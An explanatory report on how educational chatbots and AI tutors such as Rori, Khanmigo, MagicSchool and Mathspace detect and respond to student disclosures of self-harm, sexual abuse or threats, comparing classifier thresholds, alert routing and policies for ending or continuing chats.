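# How educational chatbots should respond when a student discloses self-harm, sexual abuse or a threat

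## What a high-risk disclosure is and what a chatbot can do about it

An educational chatbot is a program that schools and families use for tutoring, practice and feedback. It answers a student's typed questions, usually with a large language model, which is software that has learned to write replies from huge amounts of text. Occasionally a student makes a high-risk disclosure, which is a message suggesting self-harm or suicide, sexual abuse or sexual content involving a minor, or a threat to others. Teachers and counsellors have long had rules for responding to these disclosures. Chatbot makers have had to write their own, and their rules differ considerably from one another.

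In an invented example, a twelve-year-old is adding three quarters and two thirds with a chatbot tutor on a Thursday evening. She types, "17/12. not that it matters, i wont be here next week". Her answer is correct, but the rest of the message could mean that her family is moving, that she is going on holiday, or that she intends to kill herself. The program will reply within seconds, and its designers' earlier choices determine whether it treats the remark as a disclosure and whether it sets the next sum, asks what she meant, or stops. Those choices also determine whether any adult is told, which adult, and how soon.

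Educational chatbots receive such messages because many children who use chatbots for homework also confide in them. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 85% of those who used AI used it for schoolwork and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The definition of AI shown to the children included school tutors such as Khanmigo, but the 37% figure covers all kinds of AI.

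Estimates of how many young people seek emotional support from chatbots vary widely with the question asked. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in an earlier survey. Of these, 63% had told nobody about it. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of students in England had used AI for mental health support. The survey listed AI as one source of support among many, which the researchers think made their estimate conservative. Students who had ever self-harmed were more likely than others to have turned to a chatbot, so the students who do this may be few, but they are at higher risk than average.

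### Three kinds of disclosure

A student who writes about suicide or self-harm is the person at risk, so the chatbot's reply may itself help or hurt them. A threat against a classmate puts someone outside the chat at risk. Giving the student a helpline number does not protect the classmate; only someone outside the conversation can warn or protect them. Mistakes about threats also have different consequences, since a student who was joking may face suspension or the police.

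Sexual content is the hardest to interpret, because similar words can be misuse, a report of abuse or evidence of a crime. A thirteen-year-old who types something obscene to test the tutor needs a reprimand at most. Another, who writes that an uncle touches her, needs protection from him. A third, who mentions pictures of a classmate being shared around the year group, may be reporting illegal images without knowing it. Some victims do not see that anything is wrong. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbots' replies to invented messages. In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. Practitioners were alarmed by a reply that helped with the gift and ignored the ages.

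No single rule works for all of these, but moderation software divides messages up differently. A moderation classifier is a model that scores how likely a message is to belong to a category such as self-harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a free one, and the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the categories. One covers messages whose writers express that they are harming themselves or intend to, which fits a disclosure well. The category for minors covers sexual content that includes someone under 18, so an obscene joke about a classmate, a child's account of abuse and an adult's request for abuse material could all fall under it.

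A child who is being hit at home fares even worse. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 17 published sets of safety categories and found no explicit category for a child who reports harm by another person. Abuse appears in them repeatedly as something a chatbot must not write or a user must not ask for. The paper's example is a girl with volcano homework who mentions her sore arm and her mother's boyfriend's temper.

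### From message to action

A student's message goes through several steps before an adult acts on it, and the first is a filter. The crudest filter is a word list, which matches only exact words, so it would stop a history essay that contains "suicide" and let "i wont be here next week" through. A moderation classifier is trained on examples and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content. OpenAI's also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the whole message.

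The tutor's developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a Google course on machine learning, explains the idea using email programs, which separate spam from other mail in the same way.

When a message is above the threshold, the student gets a reply at once, perhaps a fixed text that a person wrote months earlier. The system may also send an alert to a teacher, counsellor, administrator, parent or company reviewer. The human reviewer reads the flagged message and decides what happens next, which may be nothing, a quiet word the next morning, a phone call home or an emergency visit. Escalating means passing the message to a person who can judge it and act, so an alert that nobody reads is not an escalation. If the girl with the fractions wrote on Thursday and nobody opens the alert until Monday, she gets only the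 automatic reply in between.

### Two kinds of error

A false alarm is a flagged message that, on review, needed no action of that kind. A missed disclosure is a high-risk disclosure that the system did not flag. The table shows ten invented messages, the score a self-harm classifier might give each one, and what a counsellor would have found by talking to the student.

| Student's message | Score | In fact | Flag at 0.9? | Flag at 0.5? | Flag at 0.15? |
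|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i want to kill myself | 0.96 | real | yes | yes | yes |
| this worksheet makes me want to die lol | 0.88 | not real | no | yes | yes |
| I don't want to be alive any more | 0.85 | real | no | yes | yes |
| why does Romeo kill himself? | 0.62 | not real | no | yes | yes |
| everyone would be better off without me | 0.55 | real | no | yes | yes |
| my essay is about suicide in the 1930s | 0.41 | not real | no | no | yes |
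| 17/12. not that it matters, i wont be here next week | 0.18 | real | no | no | yes |
| how do I kill a process in Python | 0.12 | not real | no | no | no |
| my phone died, can we start again | 0.05 | not real | no | no | no |
| what is 3/4 of 20 | 0.01 | not real | no | no | no |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. Sensitivity, often called recall, is the share of real disclosures that the system flags. With the threshold at 0.9, the system raises one alert, which is real, so precision is 100%, but sensitivity is only 25% because it misses three of the four real disclosures. At 0.5, three of the five alerts are real, so precision falls to 60% and sensitivity rises to 75%. The system flags the girl with the fractions only at 0.15, where sensitivity reaches 100% but three of the seven alerts are false alarms. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed disclosures,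 because the joke about the worksheet scores higher than three of the four real disclosures.

OpenAI summarises this trade-off for each category as the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier would score 1. At the model's release in September 2024, the scores were 0.872 for sexual content involving minors, 0.826 for stated intent to self-harm and 0.637 for harassment that includes a threat. These scores are only a rough guide because they depend partly on how common each kind of message is in the test data. OpenAI also took its test messages from public datasets, where the writing may differ a good deal from what children type in a maths lesson.

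The table makes the system look more precise than it would be in use, because four of its ten messages are real disclosures. Almost everything students type to a tutor is harmless, and precision drops sharply when real disclosures are rare. The school monitoring software in Lawrence, Kansas, has the same problem.

Egal and Taskin give a reason to be cautious about setting the threshold very low, even though a missed disclosure may lead to a death. Children constantly write things like "my dad yelled at me", and a classifier sensitive enough to catch the real cases would send thousands of ordinary complaints into child-protection systems that already receive too many referrals. The burden would fall mostly on the families those systems serve worst. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to skim.

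A low threshold also does little to help with a message that contains hardly any sign of danger. Children often disclose this way, a little at a time and in the middle of something else. In August 2026, Egal and Taskin gave six consumer chatbots five invented disclosures of this kind, which the chatbots had to notice themselves. None of the 30 replies asked the open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure, though all six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. Thirty replies is a small sample, but the chatbots did better when the danger was plainer in the message, which fits the gap in the categories.

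### What the chatbot can do

Ending the conversation means the chatbot stops replying, either for that chat or until a person has reviewed it, as Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, does. This prevents the chatbot from writing anything harmful, but it also leaves a student alone at the moment of asking for help. Practitioners who spoke to Cha and colleagues made this objection to chatbots that refuse to answer, and one feared that a young person who finally reaches out and gets nothing will conclude that reaching out is useless. The objection should apply more strongly to closing the chat, which is more severe than a refusal. Anthropic lets its chatbot Claude end some abusive conversations, but directs it not to do so where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

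A chatbot can redirect a student back to the lesson, or to a trusted adult or a helpline. Going back to the lesson is sensible after swearing or a silly joke, but it treats a real disclosure as a distraction. A trusted adult or a helpline can do something about the problem, but only if the student contacts them. Advice to talk to an adult can also be dangerous. One practitioner in the same interviews considered a reply that told a hungry child to speak to a parent, and pointed out that the parent's addiction might be the reason there was no food.

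The practitioners liked replies that asked questions before giving advice and left room for the young person to say more, provided that the chatbot guided them towards human help. But chatbots do this unreliably. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model that played a teenager, using scenarios that clinicians had written. Telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. It did not reduce the 52% failure rate on indirect signs of suicide risk, which are the signs a homework tutor is likely to encounter, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed close to 75%. The teenagers were simulated and another model graded the responses, so the exact percentages may not apply to real students.

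Of these responses, only an alert brings in a person who can find out what the student meant. But it reduces the student's privacy, and students who expect an alert may be less candid or may write nothing at all. Mock and colleagues cite earlier research in which adolescents often feared that their parents would find out what they told a health-care provider.

The system can also suspend the student's account. Suspension stops someone who is misusing the tutor and requires an adult to review the case before lessons resume. But to a student who has just disclosed abuse, it looks like a punishment, and it takes away schoolwork as well as the chat.

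A chatbot can combine these responses. For example, it can give the girl working on fractions a helpline number, alert her counsellor and keep talking with her, or it can alert the counsellor and close the chat.

### Who might receive the alert

A teacher knows the student and will probably see her the next day, but may have little training in judging suicide risk and may not read messages at night. A school counsellor has the training, but often has hundreds of other students and works the same hours as the teacher. Parents can be with the student within a minute, sooner than a teacher or counsellor, but they may also be the source of the harm, so Egal and Taskin reject the idea that notifying a parent is a neutral default.

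The company that runs the chatbot can keep reviewers on duty around the clock and filter out false alarms before a school or family hears of them, but its reviewers have never met the student and have only the text to go on. Police can reach a house at two in the morning and act on a threat against other people, but they can also arrest a student over a bad joke or frighten a suicidal child further. Schools cannot always choose among these recipients, because US law partly determines who must report, what they must report and to whom.

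Whoever receives the alert needs to know which student wrote the message. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots Instead of Trusted Adults*, a post by One Education, an English organisation that advises schools on safeguarding, describes how anonymous reporting tools can tell staff that a child may be in danger but give them no way to find out who. Reviewers would have the same problem with a tutoring chatbot that students can use without logging in.

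## Rori, a maths tutor that stops replying until a person has looked

Rori is a maths tutor that children use through WhatsApp. Rising Academies' *About Rori* describes it as free on any smartphone and suitable for upper primary and junior high school, in class or at home. It mostly gives structured practice, in which it briefly explains a topic, sets a question and checks the answer. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) describe adding a chat in which a language model wrote the replies. Rori's users at the time were mainly low-income students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The paper reports what the program did after a high-risk disclosure and how often students triggered that response.

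### A scripted chat and a filter

The chat was about growth mindset, the idea that ability comes with practice. The program first asked whether the student agreed that being smart is a choice. It then compared the brain to a muscle, asked for something the student had learned to do well, and finally asked which maths topic they found difficult. It ended every message with a question to keep the student on the subject. Students could type "menu" to return to ordinary maths practice. Levonian and Henkel limited the chat to eight turns in their first test and ten in the public version to stop it from wandering.

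GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the replies. A filter checked each student message before the model answered it and each reply before the student saw it. The filter's first stage was a list of unambiguous curse words, which the researchers included because parents and teachers understand a word list more easily than a statistical model. Only the second stage, a version of OpenAI's moderation classifier older than the September 2024 release, could detect a disclosure. It scored each message in eleven categories, and the researchers set a separate threshold for each.

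Levonian and Henkel treated harassment, hate, violence and most sexual content as low risk. When a message was flagged as low risk, the program left it out of the text it passed to GPT-3.5 and asked the student for a more appropriate one. The high-risk categories were self-harm, sexual content involving minors, harassment with a threat and hate with a threat. A high-risk flag ended the chat at once with a fixed message, which said that the topic sounded serious and that a real person needed to look at it and might get in touch. It ended, "Until someone has reviewed this, Rori will not reply." Taken literally, this means Rori would stop the maths practice as well as the chat. The message did not give a helpline number, suggest talking to an adult or say how long the review would take.

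The program also emailed an internal team about each high-risk flag. The team had a basic protocol for reporting disclosures such as sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts. Levonian's blog post *Monitoring student safety during generative chats* (2024) describes the dashboard staff used. It showed the highest-scoring messages in each category, along with the three messages just above the threshold and the three just below it, so that staff could quickly see whether the threshold was too strict or too loose. Staff monitored everything above a threshold, including low-risk messages, and decided whether anyone needed to follow up outside the chat.

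The blog post also says that Levonian adapted the behaviour management that human tutors use and treated student safety as content moderation. That approach suits a rude student better than one who is being hurt. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of violence or physical injury, so "my father beat me again last night" could count as low risk, and Rori would then ask the child to write something more appropriate. A child's account of sexual abuse could get the same response as an obscene joke if the message contained no sign of the writer's age. Staff might later find either message on the dashboard, but they would not get an email alerting them to it.

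### Tests with educators and students

Before any student used the chat, 17 educators and system designers from Rising Academies tried to make it go wrong, an exercise known as red-teaming. They held 57 conversations and gave negative feedback on 39 messages that the filter should have flagged. The researchers used this feedback to set the thresholds. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, a longer account of the same work, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) describe these messages as generally off-topic, disruptive, abusive or graphic. Bored or angry students write such things, but a child hinting at suicide during a maths exercise writes quite differently, so thresholds that suit these messages may be too high to flag the child's.

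The classroom test ran for three days in December 2023. During study periods, 109 students in six classrooms held 252 conversations, and the filter flagged nothing. The highest-scoring student message, a typo, scored 0.045. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 conversations and found no harmful messages that the filter had missed. Some students were playful or inappropriate, but GPT-3.5 brought them back to the topic.

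From 13 February to 1 May 2024, Rori offered the chat to new users outside school before their maths practice began. In that time, 8,168 students held 8,755 conversations and wrote 54,384 messages. The filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 of these messages, or at most 43, across 27 conversations. The table shows how the student messages scored. The paper lists self-harm as high risk but doesn't list its two subcategories separately, so the table treats all three as high risk.

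| OpenAI category | Rori's risk level | Highest score | Messages at 0.1 or above | Messages at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | low | 0.989 | 141 | 36 |
| Sexual content | low | 0.914 | 28 | 5 |
| Hate | low | 0.524 | 3 | 1 |
| Violence | low | 0.959 | 2 | 1 |
| Graphic violence | low | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm: stated intent | high | 0.743 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | high | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
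| Self-harm: instructions | high | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment with a threat | high | 0.451 | 1 | 0 |
| Hate with a threat | high | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | high | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everything that scored highly was harassment or sexual content. Only one message received a high-risk flag, and its sender was the only student the filter shut out pending a review. The team found that the flag was a false alarm. The message contained violent language that deserved a correction, but the student had not disclosed anything or shown any sign of self-harm.

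None of GPT-3.5's own messages scored above 0.044, and the researchers found none of them objectionable. The filter let through 48 conversations in which a message had scored at least 0.1. In 40 of these, a student had written something that called for caution or a correction. GPT-3.5 responded suitably in 37 and ignored the remark or equivocated in the other three. Levonian and Henkel call this failure the yea-sayer effect, a term from earlier research for a chatbot that endorses harmful content or fails to object to it. These results are out of date, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and Rori has moved to another company's model. The record of what students typed is probably still a fair guide, since it depends less on the model.

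### What zero disclosures can show

The field deployment produced no confirmed high-risk disclosures. The true rate could still be above zero, because a limited sample can easily miss a rare event. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high that rate could be.

Let p be the chance that a student message is a real disclosure that the filter flags. If messages are independent, the chance of seeing none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

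(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 54,384 messages, the bound is 3/54,384, or about 5.5 per 100,000. If flagged disclosures were more common than that, the study would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none.

Messages are not really independent, since a student in trouble may send several. Counting students instead gives an upper bound of 3/8,168, or about one student in 2,700. Rori has since reached more than 150,000 students. If each had the same short chat, the result would be consistent with anywhere from none to 55 of them making a flagged disclosure.

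The bound does not cover missed disclosures, which can be counted only by reading unflagged conversations, and the researchers report checking few of those. In the field deployment they examined 48 of the 8,728 unflagged conversations, or about 0.5%. They chose these by score, so a disclosure that the classifier had scored at 0.05 would not have been among them. The 100 conversations from the classroom test were a fairer check because they were sampled at random, but the sample was small. By the same rule, finding no missed disclosures in 100 conversations means that up to 3% of conversations could still contain one. At that rate, more than 260 of the field conversations would have. The sample also came from students in supervised classrooms, where a child may be less likely to confide in a chatbot.

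A fuller check was feasible, since reading every unflagged field conversation at half a minute each would have taken about 73 hours. Readers would still have overlooked some hints, but they could have estimated how many disclosures the classifier missed.

The kind of conversation matters too. Most students had only one, an introduction to Rori on a subject the program had chosen. Students wrote only about six messages per conversation on average, so children who disclose a little at a time had hardly any time to begin. A tutor that answers open questions every evening for a year would probably receive more disclosures, but the field deployment doesn't show how many more. Levonian and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that their work cannot inform best practice on threats of violence or sensitive disclosures because they observed no serious high-risk messages. At the time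 of the article, the team had never needed its reporting protocol.

### Rori since the study

Rori now runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's undated case study *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude*. Many students use it in Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. Claude judges written answers, steers off-topic questions back to the lesson and still runs conversations about mindset. The case study mentions "strict safety guardrails" for these conversations but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether Rori still stops replying after a high-risk flag. It also identifies Henkel as a product manager at Rising Academies, so one of the two researchers who assessed the safeguards now works on the product.

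The 2024 results will become less relevant as Rori changes. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) still describes Rori as taking students through predefined lessons, but Rising Academies is developing more open-ended ones and hopes to add voice. Henkel's vision also includes group chats with several students, where classmates would read a disclosure before any reviewer did, and a rule that ended the conversation would cut all of them off. Students may also spend much longer with Rori. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* outlines a large randomised trial in Ghana in which students would use Rori for an hour a week.

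### The case for ending the chat

Levonian and Henkel argue that after a serious disclosure it is more ethical to end the chat and pass the matter to a person than to have a language model attempt a suitable reply. They state this in one sentence, but other parts of the paper support it. A model can give incorrect or harmful advice, and GPT-3.5 sometimes let even inappropriate remarks pass. They also note that most school systems have rules on which disclosures teachers must report to school leaders, mental health professionals or the police. A well-worded reply from a chatbot does not notify any of them. In later tests with simulated teenagers, Mock and colleagues found that newer chatbots often mishandled indirect signs of suicide risk, even when told to put safety first.

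These are good reasons to have a person judge the disclosure, but weaker reasons to leave the student with nothing in the meantime. Rori could have sent a fuller reply written in advance. Educators had already written its fixed replies to low-risk messages, and they could have written one for high-risk messages that gave a helpline for the student's country, where one exists, and suggested telling a trusted adult. The program could also have left the maths practice open. Both changes would have kept the main safeguard, since GPT-3.5 would still not have replied to the disclosure.

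The researchers concede that ending the conversation is "not ideal". They suggest opening a support session with a person in the same chat, or connecting the student with contacts at their school. In the 2025 article they also consider keeping tutors simple, with clear routes to a person for students who need help a language model cannot give. They acknowledge that using two risk levels and only a handful of pre-written replies is a limitation.

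A child may also take Rori's silence more personally than its designers intended. Levonian and colleagues noticed that some students treated Rori as if it were human, and those students may feel abandoned when it stops replying. Experiments on chatbots that withdraw from suicidal users give some evidence of this effect.

### A child at home with no school attached

The field deployment was for students outside school, so the people most likely to be affected by this rule were also the hardest to help. Suppose a fourteen-year-old in Liberia is using her mother's phone one evening. Rori asks which maths topic she finds difficult, and she replies that she wants to die. If the classifier scores her message above the threshold, the chat stops and the program emails the team.

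The team has what the girl wrote and, because WhatsApp accounts use phone numbers, a way to reach the phone. It may not know her name, her address or whether she goes to school. If a reviewer calls, her mother may answer. That could save the girl's life, but if she had written instead that someone in the house was abusing her, the call could put her in danger. A text message carries the same risk, and so does Rori's fixed message, which stays in the chat where the next person to pick up the phone can read it.

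A follow-up may also arrive late. Neither paper gives the team's working hours or a target response time. Henkel told Anthropic that people in many of the regions Rori serves buy mobile data in small amounts, perhaps a gigabyte for a dollar. The phone may therefore be offline when someone writes back. If the girl is in immediate danger, a reviewer in another country also has to know whom to call in hers.

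Levonian and Henkel suggest two improvements: school contacts and a support session inside the chat. School contacts would do little for her because no school signed her up. Some commercial tutors alert a student's own teacher, which also requires a link to the school. A support session would suit her better because she is already holding the phone, and a trained person could ask whether she is safe and who else is at home before deciding whom to call. But someone who understands her language would have to be on duty that evening, which costs far more than an automatic email.

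A chatbot connected to a school can involve teachers, as Singapore plans to do. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* describes a monitoring system for the chatbot on the country's national learning platform, which teachers use in real lessons. A preliminary version is being tested. The finished system would check every conversation and notify teachers of urgent cases, and the teacher would judge the whole exchange instead of one message. To help define the risks, 12 educators read 120 conversations and discussed them in interviews. They wanted to know about students who describe stressful or hurtful events without mentioning self-harm. Rori had no category for such messages. The educators also thought accuracy mattered more than speed, partly because false alarms would make teachers trust the system less.

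A teacher who will see the student the next morning can keep that priority, at least when the danger is not immediate. Speed matters more for the girl in Liberia, because no teacher will hear about her message and Rori will not reply until someone on the team has opened the email.

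## Classroom tutors compared: alert, block, or end the chat and suspend the student

A tutor that a school sets up for its students can alert a teacher who knows the student by name, which Rori could not do. Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, does this, as do several rivals. MagicSchool and SchoolAI offer schools chatbots for many subjects. Milo answers questions about practice problems in Mathspace, a maths program, and Kira's tutor helps with coding exercises. Skill Struck has a general assistant called Chat for Schools, and Playlab lets educators build their own chatbots. All seven alert an adult to at least some high-risk disclosures, but they differ in whether the chatbot answers the student and whether the student can keep using it.

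The companies publish their rules in help pages and blog posts, but software can apply them badly. Playlab's *Safety and moderation updates* is dated 22 June 2026, and Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language* was last updated on 8 January 2026, but the other five companies don't date their help pages. Khan Academy has two nearly identical pages, and neither shows which is current. *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?* attributes the checking to OpenAI technology, while *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* describes a mix of language models and human review.

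### A suicidal statement at nine in the evening

Suppose a student at home on a Tuesday evening types "i want to kill myself" into each tutor, using a school account.

MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* puts these disclosures in its urgent tier and lets the district choose, for each category, whether to flag or block them. If the district blocks them, the student sees text the district wrote. If it only flags them, the chatbot replies as usual. That reply may include sources of help, according to Keanon O'Keefe, a product manager at the company, in Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*. The student can continue the thread even after a block.

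SchoolAI also continues the chat after a disclosure. In *How SchoolAI protects students with real-time safety monitoring*, an April post on the company's blog, Roberts (2025) promises an empathetic reply that encourages the student to go to a trusted adult. The teacher can read the chat as it happens and pause it.

When a student mentions suicide, Skill Struck's chatbot does not respond to the message or continue on that topic. The student keeps access to everything else and can resume chatting after refreshing the page, according to Skill Struck's *Why aren't students being locked out of the chat* (December 2024).

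Mathspace takes the strongest action. An automated moderator called the Mathspace Robot ends the chat, Milo gives a message directing the student to a trusted adult or a helpline, and the student is immediately banned.

The other three companies say more about what adults receive than about what the student sees. Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?* warns that the system may reject or flag a message, but does not describe a reply to a suicidal student. Playlab and Kira do not describe one either.

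Common Sense Media advises parents that a chatbot responds poorly to a crisis if it ends the conversation, or tells the user to seek help, without sharing resources or a specific hotline number. By that standard, Skill Struck's silence is a poor response. SchoolAI's and Mathspace's replies meet the standard only if they include a number, and neither company says whether they do.

The table gives each company's rules for this message.

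| Tutor | What the student sees | Does the chat continue? | Who is told | How soon | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Reply not specified; the system may reject the message | Not specified; breaking the guidelines can cost a student access | Teachers; administrators only if the district has added them | Automatic email and in-app notice | No separate arrangement described |
| MagicSchool | A chatbot reply, or the district's own text if it blocks the category | Yes | Teacher in the app; others by email if the school or district chooses | At once | Alerts continue; schools can close chat rooms or hire outside reviewers |
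| Mathspace | A message pointing to a trusted adult or helpline | No, and the student is banned until the teacher asks otherwise | Teacher, with a link to the transcript | At once | Ban lasts until the teacher acts |
| SchoolAI | A reply encouraging the student to go to a trusted adult | Yes, unless the teacher pauses it | Teacher who started the session, and anyone the school adds | At once | Some schools can limit the hours of one chat feature |
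| Skill Struck | No reply | Yes, on other topics | Teachers, administrators or both, if email notifications are on | Not specified | Not specified |
| Playlab | Not specified | Not specified | Designated administrators | At once | Alert still goes out at once |
| Kira | Not specified | Not specified | The class's teacher of record | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who opens the alert

According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, if the student was working on a Khanmigo assignment, the alert goes to the teacher who set it. Otherwise it goes to the primary teacher of every class the district has linked to Khan Academy, but not to co-teachers. Parents who signed their child up directly also get alerts. Parents connected to a school account don't, but they can find the flagged chat in their child's history. If a student with a school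 account is flagged in the evening, Khanmigo may therefore email several teachers who have gone home but not a parent who is at home with the student.

A second tier of alerts is meant for administrators. Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*, which has screenshots from May 2025, warns that nobody receives them by default. Until the district adds someone, even the most serious alerts go only to teachers. The alerts teachers receive all have the same format, whether the student swore or threatened suicide. A teacher who has had twenty emails about swearing has little reason to open the next one before morning. Khan Academy already labels serious alerts clearly for administrators, so doing the same for teachers should not be difficult.

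Khanmigo treats a message as serious, and alerts administrators, when OpenAI's moderation tool gives it a high-confidence score. But that score doesn't measure how much danger the student is in. In the invented scores from the first section, the joke about the worksheet got 0.88 and the message from the girl with the fractions got 0.18, so a system that ranks by score would send the joke to the principal and might never flag the girl's message.

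Playlab requires every organisation to name at least one administrator to receive safety notifications, and nobody can turn off self-harm alerts. Skill Struck sends alerts only if a school turns on email notifications, so a school that overlooks the setting could have a chatbot that refuses to answer a suicidal student without alerting anyone. In June 2026, Playlab was still developing a way for administrators to mark an alert as seen. Until that exists, two people who receive the same alert may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

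Schools can switch the chatbot off at night. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* describes limiting a chat feature called Sidekick to set hours, such as 8 am to 4 pm, so that no alert arrives when staff are not watching. Only schools on one of SchoolAI's plans can set these hours. MagicSchool lets teachers leave rooms open around the clock, and its monitoring keeps working, but O'Keefe says schools can pause rooms after classes. He adds that some districts pay another company to have people review flagged messages after hours.

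Closing the tutor at four prevents alerts from arriving when nobody is there to read them, but a student who wants to confide in something at nine that night will have to use another chatbot, perhaps one with no link to the school, or keep quiet. If the school leaves the tutor on, it has a record that somebody can act on the next morning, which is useful if the student is not in immediate danger. If the student is in immediate danger, using outside reviewers is the only one of these options that gets the message to a person that night.

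Schools largely decide how staff should respond to an alert. MagicSchool and Playlab both direct staff to the school's existing safety procedures. After interviewing students and a superintendent, CBS News reported in *How classroom AI Khanmigo can help students in emotional distress* that Khanmigo's flags can lead to an intervention by a mental health counsellor, but it did not establish how often or how quickly this happens.

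### A named threat

Most of the systems treat a threat such as "im going to stab marcus at the bus stop on thursday" much like the suicidal statement. MagicSchool classes a threat as specific if it includes a named target, a method or a timeline, and this one has all three. Angry talk of violence with no plan is also in the urgent tier, so a vaguer version would still get prompt attention. SchoolAI has a separate alert category for explicit threats, so a school can send them to someone other than the person who handles self-harm.

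Mathspace lists credible threats to public safety as high risk, which presumably includes a threat to stab one classmate. The student who made the threat would then receive the message about a trusted adult or a helpline, which would not protect Marcus, the classmate. The email that sends the transcript to the teacher could protect him if the teacher reads it in time.

On Playlab the email could easily come too late. Administrators receive a digest of flagged messages every 72 hours, and only self-harm messages are exempt from that schedule. If the student types the threat at 9 pm on Tuesday and means to act at 3.30 pm on Thursday, the school has 42.5 hours to respond. The message is equally likely to arrive at any point in the 72-hour cycle, so the chance that the next digest comes after the attack is (72 − 42.5)/72, or about 41%. An administrator could see the message sooner by checking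 Playlab's list of flagged messages, but alerts are meant to work without anyone having to remember to check.

A digest suits the problems Playlab designed it for, since an administrator doesn't need an email every time a chatbot writes something unsuitable. Playlab could keep the digest for those problems and still send alerts about threats against people immediately, as it does for self-harm.

### Sexual content as misconduct

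The third message is "my coach keeps asking me for naked pictures". The student has done nothing wrong, and a teacher reading the message would know at once that it was serious. But most of these companies list sexual content alongside swearing and other bad behaviour.

MagicSchool puts sexual content in its lower tier, which teachers review when they can. This category covers explicit sexual language and attempts to make the chatbot produce sexual material. The message about the coach might loosely match it, or match no category. MagicSchool's category for abusive language covers insults that a student directs at someone, and none of its categories covers a student who reports abuse. For lower-tier alerts, the company advises teachers to review the conversation, consider a follow-up, and document it if needed under the school's discipline process. It says these alerts do not need to be escalated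 to administrators.

A sensible teacher would ignore that guidance once she read the student's message. The label matters mainly because it affects how soon she reads it. It could also affect what the student is told, because a district that blocks sexual content has to write one reply for everyone who triggers the block. If district staff wrote it with obscene jokes in mind, a student who discloses abuse will probably receive a reprimand.

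Mathspace's rules could delay help further. Its help page lists "sexual content involving minors" as medium risk, along with requests for help with violence. *MiloAI just got safer*, an undated Mathspace blog post, also lists "sexual content" as medium risk. The first medium-risk message brings a warning and a one-hour block, the second a twelve-hour block, and the third a permanent ban. The company describes the blocks as time for students to reflect.

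If the system put the message about the coach in this category at 7 pm, the student would get a warning and lose the chat until 8 pm. A second attempt at 8.15 pm would close the chat until the next morning. Mathspace says that it notifies teachers straight away when something serious happens, but the email it describes goes out when it issues a permanent ban. Teachers can read the chats at any time, but under these rules a teacher who hadn't done so might hear about the coach only after the student's third attempt, and few children would try three times.

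SchoolAI emails the teacher at once, which is better, but it puts adult content in the same category as profanity and "highly sensitive topics". If a school sends alerts in that category to its counsellor, the counsellor will also receive one for every swear word. If the school sends them to the class teacher instead, the counsellor may not hear about the coach until the teacher passes the alert on.

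Khan Academy's guidelines classify sexual content as misuse. The list of things Khanmigo may flag has no category for reports of abuse, though its category for references to harm might cover some of them. A linked parent can read flagged chats, which is dangerous if the student's message is about that parent. Khan Academy tells every child that adults can see the chat history, so some children will know not to write such a message there.

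According to Kira Learning's *AI Companion*, Kira notifies the teacher if a student mentions being hurt by someone, a plan to hurt someone else or an intention to hurt themselves. The alert includes the student's name and words. Kira Learning's *Using Kira's AI Tutor* explains that Kira uses these three triggers because a mandated reporter would normally have to report them. Mandated reporters are people required by US state law to report suspected child abuse, and in many states they include teachers.

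Because Kira started from a teacher's duties, its list has a category that the other published lists lack. The companies that started from misconduct, or from a moderation classifier's ready-made categories, produced lists of things a student should not write. Egal and Taskin found the same gap in the 17 sets of safety categories they reviewed. Kira's wording may still miss some cases, since a student who is being groomed may not describe it as being hurt. The company gives no figures on how well its system recognises disclosures.

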